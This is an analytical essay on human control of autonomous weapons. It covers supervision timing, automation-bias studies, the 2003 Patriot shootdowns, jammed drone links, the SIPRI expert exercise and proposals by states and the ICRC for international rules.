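Suppose the radar takes 4 seconds to establish a track, the operator takes 4 to notice it and 8 to judge whether the object is a missile or an aircraft, and the order to hold fire takes 2 to give and carry out. The total is 18 seconds, which seems to leave 2 to spare.

In fact the operator may have no time to spare, because they have to stop the gun before it fires, not before the object arrives. If the gun opens fire when the object is 1.5 km away, it fires after 15 seconds, and the order to stop comes 3 seconds too late.

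Even if the operator had the full 20 seconds, an average total time of 18 seconds would not be safe. If times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the operator will be late about one time in four. A slow link makes lateness more likely. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response at anything from milliseconds to minutes.

Better sensors give the operator much more time. If the radar detects the object at 12 km, the operator has 35 seconds before the gun fires. Testers should time crews who do not know when an object will appear, preferably near the end of a long watch. An operator who expects a test may notice the track in one second instead of four.

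### How many weapons one person can supervise

Time also runs short when one person supervises several weapons. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced "neglect time" as a measure of a robot's autonomy, and "fan-out" as one way to measure how much attention it demands. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as

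fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. While one robot runs by itself for NT, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so one operator can manage NT/IT + 1 robots in total.

Suppose an operator can safely leave a loitering munition alone for five minutes and then needs one minute to check it. The formula gives 5/1 + 1 = 6 munitions. But an operator with six would be busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, the operator could handle at most four.

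Cummings and Mitchell also argue that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add the waiting time WT to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each munition waits a minute and a half on average, the number one operator can supervise falls from six to three. In one simulation, one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice problems. The drop was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions.

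Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Fan-Out Revisited*. They note that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long its operator *thinks* it can. In their study, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. They predict that the overestimate will be larger the more the operator misjudges the robots.

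*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a more optimistic result. In its simulations, one person could always manage at least as many robots as the formula allows. However, the robots were surveying an area, and a surveying robot that waits for attention only falls behind with its work, whereas a munition may attack while it waits.

The average workload also doesn't show how often reviews overlap. Suppose four munitions each find one possible target at a random moment within the same ten minutes, and each target takes the operator one minute to review. The operator is busy only 40% of the time, but the chance that no two reviews overlap is (1 − 0.3)⁴, or about 24%. About three times in four, then, at least one munition has to wait. If it is designed to hold fire until the operator is ready, the army loses some time, but if it is designed to attack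 unless someone objects, it may do so before the operator has seen the target.

Boulanin and colleagues cite a much more cautious rule by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Six munitions with one payload each would need 13 people, compared with one under the fan-out formula. Separate people can then watch the targets, the surroundings and the machines, which is safer but removes much of the saving in staff. A manufacturer who states that one soldier can control six munitions should therefore have to specify what that soldier does for each of them.

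### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A supervisor with plenty of time may still accept whatever the machine recommends. In the best-known military experiment on this, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

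People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, rose to 25% among those who knew a little, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be true, but changing an answer is a poor measure of automation bias, because it includes changing from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, when guessing would get 2.5.

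*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

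The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been tested extensively, but whether it was an AI or a person hardly mattered. If this holds for serving soldiers, telling them a weapon's test results could improve how they supervise it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this finding is weaker than it looks. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 trials. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer.

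Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They had 135 people act as drone operators in a simulation. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

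The gap between 8% and 58% is probably due largely to whether people could check for themselves. The cadets could compare the aircraft's features with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to rely on, and the less sure they were of it, the more readily they gave way. The experiments also differed in other ways, and Holbrook and colleagues were not trying to model real military procedures. Still, a supervisor who sees only a symbol and the label "hostile" is in much the same position as those participants.

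A third result points to distrust of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study.

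However, an officer who approves fewer of the AI's targets is not necessarily better at finding errors and may still approve the wrong ones. The extra detail made people trust the AI as much as they trusted an officer, which is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify that trust.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) may help to explain why the results differ so much. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own work, while many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. An army therefore learns most by testing its own operators with the weapon they will use.

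In the aircraft and drone experiments, people decided first and were then given the machine's answer. A supervised autonomous weapon, by contrast, carries on unless someone notices a problem and steps in. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for errors in which a person fails to act because nothing prompts them. Such experiments also don't cover possibilities that never appear on the screen. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an AI system that sorts information can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make.

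### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In late March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not respond to the radio signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture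 of the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide, three times as long as in the 20-second example. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. However, the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting would have seemed very dangerous.

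The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but that it operated largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and a failure that rare would almost certainly not occur in a few hundred trials.

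Boulanin and colleagues treat both shootdowns as cases of operators out of the loop. They cite John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who recalled that the commander in charge of the Patriots described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is part of the explanation, but the British investigators also blamed the classification criteria, the missing equipment and the training. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The crews could have held fire, but they had little information that would have led them to do so.

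Simply teaching crews to distrust their equipment would be a poor remedy. In 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, but Boulanin and colleagues cite the disaster as an example of too little trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

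### When the radio link is lost

The Patriot crews were next to their weapon, but most drone operators in Ukraine depend on a radio link. The link often fails just before impact, because jammers protect many targets and trees or hills can block the signal as the drone dives.

Both sides have responded with machine vision that keeps the drone on the operator's chosen target after the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Such figures probably come from people who build or use the drones, and the range is wide, but even a much smaller improvement would explain why armies want the technology.

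How much control this gives up depends on when the link fails. If a drone loses contact 500 metres from its target and flies at 25 m/s, it is out of contact for 20 seconds. Someone has already looked at the target and chosen it, and not much is likely to change in that time, although the software may lose a moving vehicle behind smoke and pick up another. The Molniyas described by Ukrainian investigators, by contrast, had no antennas for an operator's signal and apparently selected their final targets themselves. When a description says that a drone "completes its attack after losing contact", it is worth asking whether a person chose the object or only the area.

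An army can sometimes overcome jamming without making its drones autonomous. Both sides also fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers cannot block the signal in the fibre, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. The spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can protect targets with jammers, but if it carries on, the operator can't call it off, even when a child walks into view. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to assume that an enemy will cut the link, and to rely more on narrowly defined targets and fail-safes where this is likely. Testers can check the drone's behaviour by jamming it at random moments, before and after the operator has marked a target. They should also record how often the link works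 near real targets. If it works 60% of the time there, a supervisor can stop at most 60% of mistaken attacks.

### Telling effective control from nominal control

Control is nominal if someone has the authority and equipment to stop a weapon but in practice would not stop it when they should. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a system that officially needs human approval may really be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if people merely rubber-stamp its choices.

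The approval rate alone doesn't show how controllable a weapon is. An operator who approves every attack may be careless, or the weapon may have made no mistakes during that period. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses a better criterion: whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Testers can apply it by deliberately adding mistakes to the weapon's advice.

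Suppose testers stage 100 attacks, of which 50 are wrong. One operator stops 45 of the wrong attacks and 5 of the right ones. Another stops 5 of each. The first operator has effective control, at least in those conditions. The second stops right and wrong attacks equally often, so stopping 10 attacks at random would work about as well.

Real mistakes should be much rarer than one in two, and rare mistakes are harder to notice. A realistic trial might therefore be a four-hour watch with a single staged mistake at an unknown time. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 10% of mistakes, testers would need 29 such watches without a miss, or 116 hours. That is a lot of testing, but far less than the thousands of trials that may be needed to show that the weapon itself has a low failure rate.

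Rare mistakes also make good supervisors look bad. Suppose one attack in 1,000 is wrong, and the army employs the operator who stops 90% of wrong attacks and 10% of right ones. In 1,000 attacks, that operator will on average stop 0.9 wrong attacks and about 100 right ones. More than 99% of the interventions will be unnecessary, and a commander who sees only those figures may be tempted to tell operators to intervene less.

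Trials should reproduce the orders and pressures that operators face on real duty, as well as the screens and the radio link. The War on the Rocks essay argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether people exercise judgement or treat it as a source of delay. If an army reprimands operators for needless aborts in wartime but not in trials, the trials will overestimate how often its operators would stop a mistaken attack.

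## Choosing between the criteria and deciding how much of each

If trials show that operators miss many of a weapon's mistakes, an army can train the operators better or give them fewer mistakes to catch. To that extent, more controllability can make up for less predictability, and vice versa. This works much better for control during an attack than for control before it.

### When one property can stand in for the other

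Limits set before launch work only if the user can foresee what the weapon will do within them. A commander who sends a munition to hunt rocket launchers in a valley controls the attack only if the munition recognises launchers and the valley contains roughly what the commander thinks it does. Under the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's more exact definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, add that the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the imagined one. If it does not, more detailed instructions will not help, although physical limits still cap the damage.

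A supervisor, by contrast, only has to recognise a mistake in time, not foresee it. Supervision can therefore make up for some unpredictability if the supervisor has enough information, enough time and a working link to the weapon. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) gives the hypothetical example of software that systematically mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. A supervisor with a clear picture and a minute to study it might notice a cement mixer and recognise the error.

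A simple model shows how much of one property replaces how much of the other. Suppose an army expects 1,000 engagements, and in 2% of them the weapon does something harmful that its user did not foresee. Without supervision, 20 engagements go wrong. If supervisors stop 90% of the mistakes, 2 go wrong. If the link is also absent in 30% of engagements, supervisors can stop only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the mistakes, and 7.4 engagements go wrong. In general,

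expected wrong engagements = N × p × (1 − a × s),

where N is the number of engagements, p is the rate of harmful unforeseen behaviour, a is the share of engagements with a working link, and s is the share of mistakes that supervisors stop when they have one. To get back to 2 wrong engagements, designers would have to cut p from 2% to 2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.37), or about 0.54%. Testers would then need 553 trials without a failure to support the claim, instead of 149.

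| Supervision | Engagements that go wrong if p is 2% | Value of p needed to get down to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.2% |
| Stops 90% of mistakes, link always works | 2 | 2% |
| Stops 90%, link works 70% of the time | 7.4 | 0.54% |
| Stops 50%, link works 70% of the time | 13 | 0.31% |

The link is absent in 30% of engagements, so even training supervisors to perfection would leave 6 mistakes. If the munition instead broke off its attack whenever it had no link, only 1.4 engagements would go wrong, but the army would give up 300 attacks.

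In practice, the figures in the formula affect one another. The Stanley Center describes how overreliance on automation leads to complacency, and supervisors who rarely see a mistake are likely to relax. If cutting p to 0.54% means that they stop only 60% of mistakes, about 3.1 engagements go wrong instead of the predicted 2, though the cut is still worthwhile.

Link failures and surprises may also occur together, because an enemy is likely to protect the same targets with both jammers and decoys. Suppose the weapon goes wrong in 4% of engagements without a link and in about 1.1% of the others, so that the average is still 2%. Then 12 of the 300 unsupervised engagements go wrong, and 0.8 of the supervised ones go wrong despite supervision, for a total of 12.8 instead of 7.4. Anyone proposing to rely on supervision should therefore measure it in the conditions where the weapon is most likely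 to err.

In the model, supervision is a decision made at the last moment, but people can also reduce p beforehand, for instance by checking who has moved into the area. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, studied recent battlefield experience and concluded that controlling only the trigger pull will not adequately protect civilians.

### What specialists accepted in SIPRI's exercise

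The formula does not settle how many wrong engagements are acceptable, or whether some weapons are unacceptable whatever their error rate. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun (2024) reports how 22 experts approached such questions at an exercise that SIPRI held in Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024. Most were IHL lawyers, and the group included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, along with people from universities, civil society and the ICRC.

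They discussed two fictional loitering munitions, both meant mainly for places where nobody could contact them after launch. For each, they first considered whether its design and intended use were acceptable at all, as in a weapons review. They then received a specific mission and chose the limits they would require, for example on targets, area, duration or supervision.

Alpha-100 hunts tanks over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, using hand-written rules about their shape, heat and height. Beta-100 clears trenches. It searches 15 square kilometres (20 in the report's overview) for up to 20 minutes and attacks people who are visibly armed and in uniform. Its designers trained its software on saws, shovels and video cameras so that it would not mistake them for weapons. It holds fire if it detects someone raising their hands in surrender. Its accuracy is 85% in clear daylight and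 65% at night. In its main mission, an army uses it against mountain trenches where no one has seen civilians since the war began, though medics and journalists may be present.

SIPRI then varied the software, the targets and the surroundings.

| Version | Targets and setting | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100: hand-written rules, 85% accuracy | Tanks in an empty combat zone | Most participants tolerated it. |
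| Alpha-500: machine learning, 95% accuracy | Tanks between two villages | About half rejected machine learning outright. They also split over any use near civilians. |
| Alpha-500 with more target types, 88% accuracy | Pick-up trucks with mounted turrets, near a highway | All wanted much stricter limits, and more than half rejected such targets altogether. |
| Beta-100: deep learning, 85% accuracy | Armed soldiers in trenches | They split evenly. |
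| Beta-100 with facial recognition | Particular senior officers in cities | They split over any use near civilians. |
| Beta-100 with software that infers intent from weapons, posture and emotion | Civilians taking part in the fighting | All rejected it. |

The legal argument over the basic Beta-100 was mainly about surrender. Opponents thought the weapon too likely to attack soldiers who were wounded or giving up, and doubted that software could recognise either. Supporters replied that the users have to judge whether the soldiers are still fighting, and that the law allows some delay between this judgement and the strike. The supporters also wanted strict limits on area and time. Their reply becomes weaker the longer the weapon searches, since a whole trench of soldiers could surrender in 20 minutes.

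The participants agreed that **predictability** requires users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects reasonably well, but they disagreed about what this rules out. Many thought 85% accuracy too low for any use. Others wanted to know how the weapon fails, since a munition that hits empty ground may harm nobody. The participants agreed that accuracy of 50% or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate everywhere. But SIPRI's figures do not separate missed targets from mistaken attacks, so 50% accuracy could also describe a munition that recognises only half the tanks it passes and never attacks anything else, which would be wasteful but not indiscriminate.

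Machine learning raised Alpha's accuracy from 85% to 95%, but about half the participants objected that users would no longer understand the weapon well enough to anticipate and control what it did. The rest thought tight limits on time and area could compensate. Nearly everyone ruled out software that keeps learning to recognise targets after activation.

On controllability, there was broad agreement that users must have reasonable control over a weapon's behaviour and effects. Many took this to mean being able to supervise and cancel an attack until the last minute, except in very narrow cases, such as an attack on a large, fixed military installation with no civilians nearby. Others considered constant supervision desirable but not legally required, as long as users could exercise "situational judgement". The two groups in effect disagreed about how far predictability can replace intervention.

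SIPRI's concern with **traceability** covered assigning responsibility for violations as well as reconstructing what the software did. About half the participants wanted to prohibit the machine-learning version because investigators could not trace a violation through it. The other half replied that IHL does not require explainability, and that an army can identify who was responsible if it assigns roles clearly and limits how people use the weapon. Both groups seemed to find it highly problematic to use a weapon without a way to trace decisions made during programming and testing. The second group is right that investigators can find out who approved a weapon or chose its search area without explaining the software, but they may still need an explanation to stop the same mistake from happening again.

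Unpredictability can come from the system, the target or the environment. In the discussions Bruun draws on, most participants found a scenario problematic or worse when it had more than one of these sources. Her rule of thumb is that a predictable element has to compensate for an unpredictable one, so she suggests that states look for dangerous combinations to restrict. Restricting combinations is easier to negotiate than banning a whole technology, but the rule counts sources of unpredictability without measuring how unpredictable each one is, so a long-tested recogniser counts the same as a newly finished one.

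The exercise cannot show how much each change mattered, because SIPRI often changed several things at once. Alpha-500, for example, had new software, higher accuracy, a busier setting and a function that deactivated it if it detected a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. Bruun also gives no vote counts, so it is hard to tell how many people tolerated Alpha-100 while thinking its accuracy too low. Participants often mentioned ethical concerns without explaining them, perhaps because so many were lawyers.

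### Control that varies with the weapon and its setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard for all weapons. The Dutch government held at the time that commanders could exercise enough control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise this approach because conditions can change while a weapon is searching for a target. But they also think a ban on all autonomy would needlessly prohibit defences such as the Phalanx.

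In their view, human control must serve three purposes. People must catch failures that engineered safeguards miss, someone must be responsible if a weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime, and humans must make decisions about life and death. Responsibility depends partly on predictability. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon did may escape conviction.

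They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within a mission that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

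Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects such as missiles. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that people identified during planning, or for attacks on people in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm is a reason to return to levels 1 and 2. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the area and time are so limited that each targeting decision can be clearly traced to a person.

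Two cases show where they draw this last line. A person has still chosen the targets if an operator identifies a line of tanks and fires several missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, but a British Brimstone missile that searches a box on the map for anything that fits its profile in effect selects the target. An earlier version of Brimstone worked only in this way, so the Royal Air Force could not use it under its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

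*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) also argues that no one standard fits every weapon. A frigate's defences can fire by themselves and remain under human control if they attack only incoming missiles, for short periods, over open sea. An AI-assisted tank gun in a city would need a person who understands the situation to trigger every shot.

This approach gives a weapons reviewer much clearer guidance than "meaningful human control" does. The default is also shrewd, because a treaty with it would let one state block an exception, whereas the Geneva consensus rule lets one state block a restriction. But states with many autonomous weapons would have little reason to join.

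A more practical weakness is that the levels specify who may intervene, but not whether they would succeed. In the earlier example of a ship's gun, the operator's order to hold fire came three seconds too late, yet the gun would count as level 4. Such a gun is acceptable mainly because few things at sea resemble a missile. A person at level 2 who accepts every suggestion also adds nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to have understandable displays and proper training, but each level would also need a test with staged mistakes.

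### A risk matrix with tolerance levels

Blanchard and colleagues propose rating weapons by risk, using a framework adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An assessor considers the hazard (such as the size of the warhead), who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. Civilians who cannot leave an area, for example, are more vulnerable than those who can. The assessor then combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood to find one of four risk levels:

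| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The bands are illustrative and far too wide for weapons. The munition in the model above, with a 2% chance of going wrong in each engagement, falls in the lowest band. Its risk is rated low if the harm would be major and negligible if the harm would be serious. A munition with a 19% chance of going wrong in each engagement would get the same ratings.

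The result also depends on how many engagements the assessor counts. The chance that the 2% munition goes wrong at least once is about 22% over 12 engagements and 61% over 46. For major harm, its rating therefore rises from low risk to high and then to extreme as the army uses more of these munitions. A usable matrix would have to specify whether it rates one attack, one mission or a whole war, and have much narrower probability bands near zero.

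Its best feature is an adjustment for weak evidence. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a harm placed in the lowest band on weak evidence could count the same as a harm placed in the next band on strong evidence. A munition that might do serious harm would then move from negligible to high risk if nobody had tested it in the relevant conditions. This would give manufacturers a good reason to test in different weather conditions.

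The matrix does not determine how much risk to accept. For that, Blanchard and colleagues turn to a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × w₁) ÷ (C × w₂).

I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, C is the importance of the competing interest, such as national security, and w₁ and w₂ are their general weights. A high result favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately assign no numbers, and an example shows the problem with doing so. Suppose two states give both principles equal weight and rate the interference at 4. If one rates its security interest at 4 and the other at 16, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.25 for the same weapon.

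The formula also raises a legal difficulty, because an indiscriminate attack is unlawful however great the security interest. States could use the formula to choose among weapons that already meet the law's requirements, but not to justify one that does not.

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are partly subjective and that it is hard to say which global community should set the tolerance levels. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) includes another proposal for grading risk, a five-tier hierarchy for military AI built around testing and evaluation. Researchers are still developing these methods, and one project, PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, runs until June 2028.

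For now, a reviewer can use the matrix to decide which harms need the most attention and Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels to choose a form of supervision. The simple model then gives a rough idea of how predictable the weapon still has to be.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Soldiers panic, take revenge and misidentify people, so it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued early in the debate that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and can hold their fire for longer. He also acknowledged "daunting problems", such as recognising targets well enough. Heller is more confident, and thinks it is only a matter of time before these weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have.

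Even if he is right, an average can hide avoidable deaths. Defense One (2015) raises the case of self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, where a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10%. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention image recognisers that made similar mistakes hardly any soldier would make, such as mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

The comparison with soldiers also leaves out the option of using the same weapon under human supervision. Suppose soldiers would attack wrongly in 40 of 1,000 engagements, the weapon alone in 20, and the weapon with a good communications link and alert supervisors in 2. The weapon's advantage over soldiers would then be no reason to remove the supervisors. The comparison is a stronger argument for autonomy where supervision is impossible and the real alternative is a frightened young soldier.

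Soldiers have one advantage that an average does not capture. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, describes the danger that identical weapons can all fail together. Sauer argues that people are more resistant to mass error. Bad orders or false intelligence can mislead a whole army, but a hundred soldiers are unlikely to misread the same lorry in the same way. A fair standard for weapons would therefore limit how much can go wrong on the worst day as well as on average.

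### Surprise, and weapons that are predictably unlawful

Armed forces also want to surprise the enemy, and a requirement of predictability allows this because only the user needs to be able to predict the weapon. For example, a munition could choose at random among 50 approach routes, so that the enemy could not tell where it would come from. Its user would still know that every route ends in the same square kilometre and that the munition attacks only radars there.

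Unpredictability is seldom useful when it surprises the side using the weapon. Sauer describes a RAND wargame in which players set their forces to fully automatic to show resolve. When the systems met a situation nobody had anticipated, they responded with force and caused an escalation the players had not intended.

Predictability is a military disadvantage if the enemy learns the rules. Soldiers who know that Beta-100 spares anyone with raised arms could raise theirs whenever they hear it and pick up their rifles again after 20 minutes. An army can keep some details secret, but it cannot remove this weakness without also removing protection from soldiers who really are surrendering.

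A weapon can also be predictable and controllable but still unlawful. A munition that attacks every vehicle on a road is predictable, and its user could have a perfect abort link and choose never to use it. A standard must therefore also specify which targets and effects are permissible. Predictability still helps, because a reviewer who can foresee that a weapon will attack ambulances can reject it before anyone uses it.

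### Whether a person must decide on killing

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. Sauer argues that a weapon that selects people by algorithm violates their dignity by reducing them to data points. He thinks this holds even if the weapon kills only combatants, because they have dignity too. He compares his argument to a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even to save people on the ground.

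The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that killing with autonomous weapons is wrong because the relationship between killer and victim is missing. Even in war, he says, a decision to kill must be compatible with recognising the other as a person, and when an autonomous weapon attacks, in a sense nobody has decided whether its target should live or die. Susanne Burri replies that such a weapon is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her reply overlooks that people send the weapon, unlike the lion, and that they may be the ones who fail to show respect.

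Critics often complain that dignity has no agreed definition, but Sauer fairly replies that the law relies on proportionality, which is also hard to define. Artillery is a more serious problem for his argument. Gunners who shell a trench kill people they have never seen and know nothing about. If this is compatible with dignity because an officer decided to attack that trench, sending Beta-100 there for five minutes could be too, because the officer would be making much the same decision. The dignity objection is more convincing against a weapon that searches a city for hours for anyone who fits a profile, because no one has decided to attack any of those people in particular.

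Sauer would allow far fewer exceptions than this. His example of an exception is a ship that relies on automatic fire to survive a mass missile attack, even though a crewed aircraft may be among the attackers. A survey by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants new law on these weapons, found that 61% of people worldwide opposed them in 2018. Sauer reports that their main reason was moral, not legal or strategic.

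Neither test results nor an abort link can resolve this objection, because the machine still chooses whom to attack unless someone stops it. Those who accept the objection need a separate rule, which could require either that a person choose or approve every human target or that autonomous weapons attack only objects. They would also have to decide whether a tank with a crew counts as an object. A few participants in SIPRI's exercise thought it might not, and that view could rule out even the use of Alpha-100 that most of the others had tolerated.

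## Writing the criteria into an international text

The ICRC proposed an objects-only rule in May 2021, when it called on states to negotiate new binding law banning autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It also wanted to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on where, for how long and at what scale they operate, and on their use near civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. In August 2026 the ICRC was still asking states for the ban on autonomous weapons used against people, and for a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026).

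### Bans based on predictability, on control and on existing law

China put more emphasis on control. Its 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It lists five features of unacceptable weapons: the weapon is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time.

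The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, and on that reading the ban would cover almost nothing. For example, it would not cover a munition that searches a city with fixed software and no radio link, because the munition does not evolve. But that munition is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons that worry people also fall into neither of the paper's two categories.

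In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that stay close to existing IHL. The articles would prohibit, for example, weapons designed to attack civilians or to conduct attacks in which civilian harm would invariably be excessive. They include testing, training and limits on a weapon's operation as measures that help a state obey the law.

| Proposal | Predictability | Control | What it would ban |
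|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | A condition every weapon must meet | Required of the weapons that remain, along with other limits | Weapons with effects that are too unpredictable, and weapons that target people |
| China, 2022 | Counts against a weapon if it evolves beyond what people expect | Central: people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon | Weapons with all five features |
| United States and allies, 2023 | Matters as far as existing IHL requires it | A means of obeying IHL | Weapons designed for unlawful attacks or incapable of lawful use |

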